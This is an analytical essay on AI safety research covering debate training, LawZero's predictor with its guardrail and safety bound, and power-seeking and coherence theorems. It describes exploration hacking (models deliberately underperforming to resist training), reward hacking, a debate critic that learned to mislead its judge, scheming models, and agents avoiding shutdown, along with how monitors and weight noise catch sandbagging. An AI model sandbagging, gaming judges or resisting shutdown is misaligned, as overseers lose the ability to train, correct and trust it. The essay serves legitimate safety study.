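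Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, but only if the model tries that behaviour in training. In exploration hacking, a model avoids certain behaviour that would be rewarded, so that training does not reinforce it. Suppose Bob could detect many of Alice's false answers with a certain method, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of using it in each debate. The method would then have only about a 1% chance of appearing at least once in ten million training debates. In the safety case, a single model plays both Alice and Bob in training, so it could keep giving false answers as Alice by deliberately failing to expose them as Bob.

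If Bob were exploration hacking, the training record would look the same as at a real equilibrium. His reward would level off, and no strategy in the record would do better than the one he settled on. Saying that he isn't exploration hacking means that he would have gained little from strategies he never used. Someone could refute this by finding a much better strategy, but failing to find one doesn't prove it. Testers face a similar problem with a system that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

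The problem is still easier than proving that a model has no hidden goals. As Buhl and colleagues point out, developers only need to show that the model isn't giving up much reward, and the game defines reward exactly. A model that avoids some strategies but earns just as much without them doesn't weaken the equilibrium theorem, which depends only on α.

They propose six kinds of evidence but say that nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee. The most direct evidence comes from training Bob further while Alice stays fixed. If her payoff barely falls, Bob was probably already close to his best response. This measures the right quantity, but if Bob avoided a strategy in the original training, he may avoid it in the extra training too. Training a new Bob from a different model would make the test more convincing.

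Developers could also let a trusted model make many attempts at Bob's role and keep the best one. If that attempt beats Bob's, Bob has missed a better strategy. But a trusted model is likely to be weaker than Bob, so it would miss strategies that only a stronger model could find. Another proposal is to train a model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. This model would have to learn from cases where exploration had increased reward, and those cases come from models that did explore.

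Two of the proposals involve looking inside the model. One is to explain from the network's internals why training levelled off, and the other is to look for signs in the weights that some additional training data would have an unusually large effect on reward. These have the best chance of separating a real equilibrium from a false one because they don't rely only on the model's outward behaviour, which could be misleading. But Buhl and colleagues present them as early ideas, not working methods.

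The remaining proposal is to build models that hack exploration on purpose and see which countermeasures work. Jang, Falck and colleagues have since done this in *Exploration Hacking* (2026). They fine-tuned language models to underperform deliberately on biosecurity or AI research tasks, then tried to recover the lost ability with reinforcement learning. Some of the models resisted this training while still doing well on related tasks, so exploration hacking is possible in practice, at least for models trained to do it.

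The countermeasures worked fairly well. Monitors that read the models' reasoning or only their actions could detect the behaviour, as could adding random noise to the weights. Fine-tuning on examples of good performance quickly restored the hidden ability. That is encouraging for tasks where such examples exist, but in a debate about a question beyond human ability, nobody may be able to show how Bob should have played. The researchers also chose fairly simple strategies for the models to follow, so a model that developed its own might be harder to catch.

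Jang and colleagues also found that current frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they know enough about their training. The models did this more often when they picked up the information from their surroundings than when the instructions supplied it. Reasoning about this strategy is much easier than carrying it out consistently through a whole training run, and the study doesn't show that any model has carried it out without being trained to. The study also didn't test debate training.

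### A protocol with a fixed opponent

The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) avoids much of this difficulty by replacing Bob's probabilities with a simple procedure. Brown-Cohen wrote the paper with the three researchers who corrected his earlier theorem.

Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and answers each one, and these answers must together imply her main answer. Bob calculates the breakdown's fractional block sensitivity, which equals the smallest ρ for which the breakdown is stable. If this exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob uses the same calculation to set each subclaim's probability, draws one at random, and the debate continues on that subclaim. After d steps, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

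Suppose Alice claims that two thirds of the published papers support a conclusion, when in fact most don't. She must then have misdescribed at least a quarter of the papers she counts as favourable, so if Bob checks one of those at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding an error. If she had claimed 50 favourable papers out of 99, a single false one could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The sensitivity limit lets him reject that argument without checking any.

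In general, if Alice's current answer is false, Bob's next pick leads to another false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. She therefore loses a debate about a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 2 and d = 5, this bound is 1 in 32, so 95 debates about the same question expose a false answer with 95% probability. With ρ = 4, it takes about 3,070 debates, whereas checking everything would mean judging 9.5 billion final claims if each claim has 99 subclaims.

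This result is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate in two ways. It holds for each question separately, rather than only on average over many questions. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is each player's best choice whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, possibly in a complicated way.

Bob also no longer has to know which subclaims are false. He only has to solve a standard optimisation problem and make a random choice. An ordinary program could do both, so nobody has to assume that training taught him to play well. If Alice held back, she could only lose more debates, and the developers could see those losses.

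Developers could measure how honest Alice is. With ρ = 2 and d = 5, if she answers 1% of questions falsely, she loses at least 1 debate in 3,200. If n tests produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. So if Alice lost none of 9,600 debates on randomly drawn questions, developers could be 95% confident that she answers at most 1% of such questions falsely. This test replaces the assumption of equilibrium with the usual assumption that later questions come from the same source as the test questions.

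The theorem also assumes that human judgement of the final claims is correct, so systematic errors in that judgement could still produce false answers. People must be able to recognise when a breakdown is valid, meaning that correct answers to the subclaims would settle the main claim. For the protocol to be useful, Alice must find breakdowns with low sensitivity and be able to answer the subclaims. If developers train Alice with debate but deploy her without it, they must also assume that she answers as she did in training.

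The number of debates can't be reduced much without changing the setting. Li and colleagues prove that any method that can only ask human judges questions needs a number of questions proportional to ρ^d in the worst case, even when Bob is honest and the whole breakdown is visible.

### Whether debate helps judges

No published experiment seems to have trained language models with either protocol. The available evidence comes from simpler debates, usually with one or a few exchanges and no recursion.

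The most relevant paper is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell. When the same model also played a critic who argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers.

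The gain in peak accuracy is small, but stability over long training is valuable because developers who lack correct answers can't tell when to stop. The success depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Training itself may have worked well here, since the critic found a winning strategy, but because the judge was biased, that strategy wasn't honest. Kenton and colleagues think this is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

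*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches a favourable conclusion about the scores weak judges give to stronger models' answers. It also cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, though success rates fell in all four as the gap grew.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments before non-expert human judges. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but accuracy didn't improve when a single model argued for one answer. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8%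 to 65.3%.

Since each judge chose between two statements, 57.6% is only a little better than guessing. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the increase on those questions, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

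These judges had to assess a whole argument about an unfamiliar subject. The theorems require judges to be right only about the small claims left at the end of a recursive debate, which should be easier. But judges must be right about those claims almost every time, and an AI system trained against the judges would have learned where they make mistakes.

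## A predictor trained to be indifferent to its effects

Debate training rewards a model for winning, so a biased judge can teach it to mislead. The same problem can arise whenever training rewards a system for the effects of its answers, because the system can then learn to choose answers for those effects. LawZero, a nonprofit started by Yoshua Bengio, wants to build a powerful predictor that never receives such a reward. In LawZero's paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026), Bengio's team bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. LawZero's press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the result as a formal case resting on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

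### A predictor and the code around it

The predictor receives a question, such as how likely a drug is to damage the liver given certain trial results, and returns a probability. Training pushes it towards the Bayesian posterior for a fixed dataset, and the team assume realizability.

Before training, developers rewrite the data to separate facts from claims. "The Earth is flat" becomes "this source wrote in 2025 that the Earth is flat", which is true even though the claim is false. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of an internet flooded with flat-Earth text. An ordinary language model would start to repeat the claim, while LawZero's predictor would mainly learn about the people who make it. The predictor treats the claim's truth as a hidden variable, to which it must assign a probability. A second component,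 the Explainer, proposes hidden variables that might account for an observation.

The predictor takes no actions. Separate code, called the scaffold, decides what to ask it and what to do with the answers. The scaffold could, for example, use the predictor as a guardrail on another AI's actions. The whole system may therefore be an agent even if the predictor isn't.

### Consequence-invariance

Informally, nothing in training may reward or select a predictor because of the effects its answers would have. This requirement covers the objective, the rule for updating the network and the choice of which saved version to keep. The predictor can still learn to forecast consequences. For example, training may penalise it for an inaccurate flood forecast, but may not reward it because its forecast prevented the flood.

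A predictor can be accurate and still influence what happens, because some forecasts make themselves true. In the paper's example, a point moves one step left or right at a time, and any published forecast from 25% to 75% for a step to the right becomes the true probability of that step. A predictor can therefore steer the point to +5 by forecasting 75% whenever the point is to the left of +5 and 25% whenever it is to the right, and every forecast will be perfectly calibrated.

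The formal definition uses symmetry to exclude this. Take any relabelling σ of possible worlds that leaves the past alone and preserves the prior probability of every event. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ, its probability for an event y given x equals its probability for the relabelled event given the relabelled x:

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

In the example, σ can swap left and right if the prior treats the two directions alike. A consequence-invariant predictor must then give a right step at +2 the same probability as a left step at −2. The predictor that steers towards +5 gives them 75% and 25%, so it isn't consequence-invariant. But a predictor that steers towards 0 meets this requirement, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many symmetries the world has, which the team say they have not analysed.

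They prove that the Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant. A partly trained predictor usually isn't, because its errors are asymmetric, so they instead require the training process to be symmetric, meaning that an update must treat a predictor and its relabelled version alike.

### The guardrail and the safety bound

The developers choose a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human control. For each answer, the guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer, rather than staying silent, would raise the log-odds of H. The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that H happens to the probability that it doesn't, so raising the probability of H from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7. If the answer would raise the log-odds by at least a threshold α, the guardrail withholds it.

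A predictor counts as dangerous if using it with its guardrail for the whole deployment raises the log-odds of H by more than a second threshold, A_safe, compared with never answering. These log-odds are calculated under the ideal posterior, not from what happens in the real world. A predictor that causes harm can therefore count as safe if the posterior underestimates that harm because the data contain little evidence about it.

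The theorem states that after any number of training steps t,

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The probability is over the randomness of training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. The other terms are defined by sorting all predictors into narrow loss bands. Predictors in the same band are about equally far from the ideal posterior, as measured by the training objective. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous fraction within a band.

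The proof is short. In each band, the dangerous fraction before training is at most R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, so the dangerous fraction after training is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it has the same bound.

The team calls the theorem "algebraic" once the condition on C_bad is granted. That condition is easy to satisfy because it only requires C_bad to be finite. The bound is C_bad times the fraction of each band that is dangerous at the start. If that fraction is a thousandth, a C_bad of 1,000 covers anything training could do, but the bound is then 100%. The only empirical claim is that the product is small. Consequence-invariance is the team's reason for expecting C_bad to be small, not a premise of the proof.

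The argument also requires the guardrail to work when the predictor is the ideal posterior itself, and checking answers one at a time doesn't ensure this. Suppose 10,000 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.001, just under the threshold, and the increases add up to 10. That multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and turns a one-in-a-million risk into a 2% risk. If even the ideal posterior raised the risk this way, many predictors close to it would probably be dangerous too, and R_shell would be large.

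### Assumptions about the training procedure

Consequence-invariance is mostly a property of the training procedure, so an auditor with the code and records could check the informal version. They would look for rewards from users, reinforcement learning on results in the world, and selection of saved versions by how well they did in deployment. Changes made between training runs would be harder to audit. The requirement allows developers to add post-deployment observations to the next dataset as ordinary evidence. But a company that redesigns its predictor until customers are happy is also selecting predictors by their effects, even if each run meets the requirement.

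The symmetry version is much stronger, and the team admit that it is hard to test from a system's behaviour. It probably isn't exactly true of any ordinary neural network, because a relabelling can turn a short, common sentence into a long, strange one, and a network learns about the two at different rates. It is still unclear how the informal and formal versions relate, though the team argue that rewarding a predictor for bringing about preferred futures violates both.

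The next assumption is that initialisation, the random choice of starting weights, doesn't favour dangerous predictors. Developers can also inspect part of this. The design starts from random weights rather than from an existing language model, which would carry over what it had learned from imitating people. Developers can also start the network's probabilities near 50%, which makes it less likely to begin with the confident "no harm" answers that a dangerous predictor needs.

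R_shell is about randomly initialised networks that already have a given loss, including the very low loss of a fully trained predictor. Nobody will ever draw a network with loss that low by chance. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a random network is unlikely to have a persistent goal because that takes many coordinated choices. This is convincing for typical random networks, which can't do anything. But a random network that predicted the world well would already require many choices to be coordinated by chance, so it is much less obvious that it would lack goals.

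### How rare dangerous predictors are

The rarity assumption is about how trained models behave on questions nobody has asked, so inspecting the procedure cannot confirm it. The team argue that serious harm requires many errors in the same direction. In their example, the predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to gradually harm 100 users, with 100 critical turns in each conversation, the predictor has to wrongly approve all 10,000 turns. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction of the band that is dangerous is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

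The table shows the bound for this value and some less extreme ones, with C_bad set to 10 throughout.

| Assumed R_shell | Bound | Bound if dangerous predictors are a thousand times more common |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−20,000 | 10^−19,999 | 10^−19,996 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | trivial |

An error of a factor of a thousand makes no practical difference in the first row but makes the guarantee useless in the last. It helps that the bound grows only in proportion to R_shell, but relying on the guarantee still requires knowing roughly which row applies.

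The chatbot falls in the first row because a predictor's errors on different turns are assumed to be independent. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 predictors in the band has a blind spot for gradual manipulation and approves all 10,000 turns, while the rest make independent errors 0.9% of the time. About 1% of predictors still err on any given turn, but R_shell is now at least 1 in 1,000 instead of 10^−20,000. The team correctly say that their figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but without something close to independence there is little reason to expect an astronomically small number.

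Shared causes of error seem common in neural networks. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley and colleagues, reported that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can make it misbehave broadly. Those models were first trained to imitate human text, which LawZero's design avoids, so the result doesn't directly apply to that design. But it does show that a single cause can produce bad behaviour across many situations.

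An appendix gives a more careful version of the rarity argument. Within a loss band, the probability that a trained predictor is dangerous is at most

exp(K + K_μ + ln N − dΨ).

Here d is roughly the number of questions the predictor can answer, and Ψ measures how quickly dangerous error patterns become rare as d grows. Larger values of the other terms make harm more likely. N is the number of different error patterns that would cause the harm, K_μ measures how much random initialisation favours such patterns compared with a neutral count, and K measures how much more likely training then makes them. The team expect dΨ to be far larger than the other terms, because the predictor answers an enormous number of questions and the harm involves relatively few.

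A simple example shows where the exponential comes from. Suppose a predictor's errors vary in 10,000 independent directions, 100 of which matter for the harm. If no direction is favoured, those 100 will contain about 1% of the total squared error on average. If a predictor is dangerous only when they contain at least 5%, the formula in the appendix limits the probability of a dangerous predictor to about 10^−90. But if the training objective penalises errors in these 100 directions so little that they typically contain 5% anyway, the bound disappears, even though the numbers of questions and directions haven't changed. The team acknowledge this weakness.

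### The dispute over counting possible models

In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a counting argument with the opposite conclusion. A schemer is a model that performs well in training because this helps it pursue some later goal. Non-schemers need fairly specific goals to earn high reward, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since nearly all of them give it a reason to do well in training. So there are "more" schemers among the models that earn high reward and, other things equal, we should expect training to select one.

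Carlsmith counts goals, while LawZero counts patterns of answers. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small volume of the space of predictors. If each wrong answer is a separate accident, 10,000 coordinated ones are almost impossible. But if a single goal inside the network can produce all of them, their coordination requires no further coincidence, and many different goals would have this effect. Carlsmith's argument is about models trained for reward, so it applies less well to LawZero's predictor, which isn't trained that way. Still, the kind of common cause he identifies would make R_shell much larger.

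Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attack Carlsmith's argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They argue that the same kind of counting would also imply that neural networks always memorise their training data and fail on anything new. There are about 10^301 possible sets of answers to 1,000 new yes-or-no questions, and only one is entirely right, so by this reasoning a network that fits the training data should practically never get the new questions right. Real networks often do well on new questions, so something is wrong with this way of counting.

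In the discussion that followed, a defender of counting arguments objected that the parody counts the wrong things. The defender proposed counting infinite bit strings instead, treating each as a program that may ignore everything after some point. A program of k bits then accounts for a share 2^−k of all strings, so short programs that generalise outweigh long ones that memorise. The parody fails under this count, but the argument for scheming might survive if a schemer has a short description. The reply was that this count is no longer impartial, because it gives exponentially more weight to shorter programs, which is a substantive assumption about what training favours.

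The response seems right, and it applies to LawZero as well. A count of models is informative only if we also know how likely training is to reach each one. The parody shows that a neutral count of behaviours can be wrong about real networks by hundreds of orders of magnitude. In LawZero's formula, K_μ and K are supposed to account for that difference, so a huge d doesn't justify assuming that they are small compared with dΨ. Networks' preference for simple patterns may well favour honest predictors, but that claim needs support beyond the geometry of a neutral count.

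Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compares counting arguments to the creationist claim that functional proteins are too rare for evolution to have found them. That claim ignores selection. LawZero's argument is better because C_bad explicitly allows for selection, and consequence-invariance is a reason to think that training doesn't select for danger. But selection also produces traits that were not themselves selected for. For example, blood is red because haemoglobin is red, not because redness helped anyone survive. If an internal goal or a habit of strategic planning came with accurate prediction in the same way, C_bad could be large even if training rewarded only accuracy. Whether this would happen is probably the main disagreement between sceptics and supporters of the theorem.

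### Getting at what the predictor believes

Someone who relies on the guardrail also has to assume that its answers express what the predictor has learned about the world. Researchers call the problem of ensuring this "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. When asked whether an action will cause harm, the predictor might instead answer whether a well-informed person would say so. That answer usually matches what the predictor has learned, so the difference might add little to the loss. The two differ when people would miss a danger, which is when a guardrail is most needed.

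The design has some protection against this. For every claim someone makes in the data, the Explainer must include a hidden variable for whether the claim is true. The team expect these variables to acquire their ordinary meaning because a single fact explains many statements, measurements and translations more simply than a separate account of each speaker. Auditors can check whether the training procedure includes the variables, but what the variables come to mean is a property of the trained model. Developers can only test that meaning on samples, for example by checking whether the answers stay consistent when they paraphrase a question or replace "X is true" with "experts say X".

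Bengio says that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. In the paper, the team write more cautiously that they have solved ELK only partly and that beliefs the network can't put into words might stay hidden. They add that the safety theorem doesn't need a full solution, since a predictor counts as dangerous only if its answers lead to harm. This is true of the theorem as stated, but a single misunderstanding of "harm" could affect every guardrail query, so the rarity assumption has to cover failures of elicitation too.

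### Possible refutations and existing criticism

The team propose training many predictors from different random starts, grouping them by loss, and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many dangerous predictors within a narrow band of loss would refute a claim that R_shell is small. To test whether training adds to the danger, researchers could check whether anything the training algorithm responds to, such as the size of its updates, predicts which of two equally accurate predictors is dangerous. The team concede that such searches can refute the rarity claim but can't certify it.

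Empirical validation has been left to future work, and no published experiment seems to have measured either R_shell or C_bad. A sensible first experiment would use a toy world in which researchers can compute the ideal posterior and define a harm exactly.

The argument covers only danger from the predictor itself. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, harm from a single mistaken answer, rigged data, several predictors interacting, or agents built on top of one. The team also assume that withholding an answer is safe, which would be false for a system that warns of earthquakes. They leave the choice of H to people, noting that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve alignment by itself.

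Forecasts that affect their own outcome are still a problem. If a bank would survive if the predictor announced a 5% risk of collapse but fail if it announced 95%, either forecast could be accurate. The scaffold must choose between them, using explicit criteria that people can audit. To keep that choice out of training, the developers ask the predictor what would happen if it gave various answers. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such questions accurately is still an open problem.

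Most published criticism addresses Bengio's earlier description of the Scientist AI, not this theorem. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, objects that a system can't learn what causes what without acting, and that laboratories whose AI can experiment will stay ahead. The first objection is too strong, because the dataset can include experiments that people have already run, such as randomised drug trials. But a predictor that can't choose the next experiment may still learn more slowly, so the objection about competition is harder to dismiss. The post also points out that an honest answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building a dangerous agent. LawZero would rely on the guardrail to withhold that answer, which works only if the predictor foresees the harm and the developers' H includes it.

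*AI Safety* (2026) is more favourable and treats the Scientist AI as one component of a larger system, alongside independent verification and operational controls. This seems the safer way to use it, because those controls could still catch a harmful action if the rarity assumption were false.

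## Theorems about power-seeking and rational agents

LawZero's argument requires dangerous predictors to be rare among the models that training could produce. Other researchers have counted possible goals and concluded that most would give an AI agent a reason to avoid shutdown and keep its options open. The assumptions behind this alarming result need the same checks as those behind a safety guarantee.

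In 2012, before the theorems were proved, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some aims, like acquiring resources and staying switched on, help with such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

### Counting goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of this for a simple kind of agent. The agent moves between a finite number of states, collects a reward in each, and follows an optimal policy, one that earns as much reward as possible.

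Suppose the agent has two buttons. The left one shuts it down, and it stays in that final state forever. The right one leads to a room from which it can go to any of three other final states and stay there. Only the reward in the final state matters. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each final state is equally likely to have the highest one, so there is a 75% chance that the optimal policy is to press the right button. With 99 final states beyond the room, the chance would be 99%.

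The theorem doesn't require rewards to be random. Any four different numbers, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the largest number in 6 of them, and another state gets it in the other 18. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they are counting rearrangements of the same rewards in this way. They acknowledge in a footnote that some rearrangements may be more likely in practice than others.

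They define a state's power as the reward per step that an optimal agent could expect to earn after leaving it, averaged over a range of reward functions. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2 and the room has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

This definition of power doesn't by itself imply that optimal agents seek power. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. The first action keeps a third final state within reach, but it delays an agent that would do best in one of the other two. Turner did have to soften an early claim that was closer to being true by definition. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, he explains that one relationship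 he had shown was "a bit tautological", because both sides of the equation depended on the same variable.

### Agents that are not optimal

Real agents rarely find the best possible policy, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision-making process is retargetable if, whenever its settings (such as the rewards) lead it to one kind of outcome, rearranging those settings would lead it to another kind.

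In the two-button case, any reward function that makes the agent choose shutdown can be turned into three that make it press the right button, by swapping shutdown's reward with that of one of the three other final states. No two of the original functions produce the same new function, so at least three times as many rearrangements of the rewards make the agent press the right button as the left. In general, n distinct swaps of this kind give a ratio of at least n to 1.

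This covers many more agents, including ones that learn by trial and error. It also covers an agent that picks a final state at random, which would press the right button three times in four without wanting anything. "Tends to seek power" therefore describes how often something happens and doesn't imply that the agent is trying to get power.

Turner and Tadepalli also speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable and will therefore produce stronger power-seeking tendencies. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an early learning algorithm called DQN can't find its way out of the first room, so no change to the rewards would make it leave. An algorithm that explores well can reach far more outcomes, most of them outside that room. It is plausible that better methods are more retargetable, but a method that can train an agent towards almost any outcome can also train it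 towards a safe one, and the number of outcomes is not enough to predict which one developers will choose.

### Whether training meets the assumptions

The theorems count every rearrangement of the rewards once, but developers don't choose among rearrangements at random. If they want an agent to accept shutdown and have a 99% chance of making that its best option, it will press the left button 99% of the time, however many states lie beyond the room. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

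A more basic doubt is whether a trained system pursues a reward function at all. Turner and Tadepalli say they use the term loosely, and they cite a 2022 essay in which Turner argued that reward changes a network during training but doesn't ensure that the network will try to get reward in new situations. If Turner, the main author of the theorems, is right, a theorem about policies that maximise reward describes agents that training may never produce. This may be the most important limit on the theorems. Turner and Tadepalli add that their results aren't worrying if the AI shares human interests, isn't retargetable, or is retargetable only over its immediate actions and not over final outcomes. Both papers state that they don't prove future AI will seek power.

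Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to extend the theorem to trained agents. They assume that the agent learns a reward function for which its behaviour in training was optimal, and that it is equally likely to learn any such function. The learned function may differ from the one its developers used. Rewards in states the agent never visited don't affect its behaviour in training, so they can be rearranged freely.

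The agent then enters a new situation, from which it can't return to any state it visited in training. It can either shut down or reach n states that it could revisit indefinitely. Krakovna and Kramar prove that it avoids shutdown for n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals. With three such states, this fraction is again 3/4.

The assumption of a random choice looks doubtful even in the paper's own example. In the game CoinRun, developers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end, so it had learned a goal its developers didn't intend. But if its rewards in unfamiliar levels had been a random draw, it would have had no particular reason to run to the end. It carried over a simple goal that resembled the intended one, so counting all compatible goals equally would have predicted its behaviour badly. The same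 objection applies to other counting arguments about what training produces.

The theorem also requires rewards that are never negative and an agent that gives enough weight to future rewards. The agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, but can collect the reward for a revisitable state repeatedly. If every reward were between −1 and 0, as when developers penalise the agent for each step, the same reasoning would usually favour shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar state these conditions and call for research into how likely they are to hold. Developers could test the prediction by training many small agents from different random starts, giving each a shutdown button in an unfamiliar situation, and comparing the share that avoid shutdown with n/(n + 1).

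### From avoiding shutdown to taking control

The philosopher David Thorstad has written the most detailed critique of these theorems. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) raised five objections, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) developed the main ones. He points out that an argument that predicts human extinction or permanent loss of control needs a very strong premise, namely that many intelligent agents would seek so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

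The theorems don't establish that premise. They show that many reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, and they define power as the ability to achieve goals, which could include harmless ones such as saving the whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense, but they say that nobody yet formally understands when power-seeking would disempower other agents. Thorstad also cites an argument by Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

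Thorstad's most effective objection concerns how the theorems describe shutdown. Suppose developers replace the single shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, a large set of harmless states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland has nine final states, the two-button agent has twelve in total. The right button leads to only three of them, so it is now optimal with probability 1/4. If counting states is a reliable guide, developers can solve the problem by building a Dreamland. One could reply that a sensible agent would value the nine ways of counting sheep about equally. But then the number of states doesn't predict what the agent will do, and the original argument that agents would avoid shutdown relied on that number.

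The theorem was supposed to work without an assumption about what the agent cares about. A defender could reasonably say that the three states beyond the room differ in ways that matter, while the states in Dreamland don't, but this defense makes such an assumption.

Thorstad also objects that facts about rearranged goals are weak evidence about an agent with a particular goal. He values helping an old lady across the street and strongly disvalues robbing her. The mathematical possibility of swapping those two values doesn't show that he could easily have ended up preferring to rob her. He thinks an imperfectly trained superintelligent system could likewise learn that disempowering humanity is worse than shutting down.

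This is also an empirical claim, and Thorstad's evidence for it is thin. He cites research on language models' moral judgements and describes asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answers in conversation are weak evidence of how it would act as an agent. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 could presumably have explained why breaking into a company's computers is wrong. That attack was nothing like an attempt to disempower humanity, so it doesn't refute Thorstad, but it suggests that understanding why an action is wrong doesn't always stop an agent from taking it.

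*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that there is some truth in instrumental convergence, but argues that it often doesn't help predict behaviour, because in many situations an agent's options can't be ranked by any relevant notion of power. Predictions should work better for agents with a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. If so, the theory is most useful for the systems that researchers can't safely test.

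### Any behaviour maximises something

The power-seeking theorems assume that an agent has a reward function. Another group of results, often called coherence theorems, seems to show why a capable agent would have something like one. In the best known of these, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions, the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, where utility is a number attached to each outcome.

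People usually expect capable agents to satisfy these conditions because agents with inconsistent preferences can end up worse off by their own choices. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple. It will pay a penny for each swap to a fruit it prefers, and after three swaps it will have the fruit it started with and three fewer pennies. Some people have concluded from this that advanced AI will be goal-directed, meaning it will consistently do whatever makes certain outcomes more likely.

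In 2018, the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that this conclusion doesn't follow. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarises the reason, which is that whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that ranks that exact history above every other. A robot that spins in circles for a year perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the history in which it spins and 0 to all the rest. The agent that paid three pennies for nothing may likewise have preferred the history with the three payments to every other.

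The claim that an agent maximises *some* utility function over whole histories is vacuous, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is still informative about a fixed list of outcomes.

### What a theory forbids

Economists have worked out how to separate the part of a theory that evidence could refute from the part it couldn't. *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content* (Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya, 2010) defines a theory's empirical content as its "falsifiable closure", the smallest weakening of the theory that contains only falsifiable claims. The 2014 journal version defines it equivalently, as the least restrictive theory that no observation could distinguish from the original.

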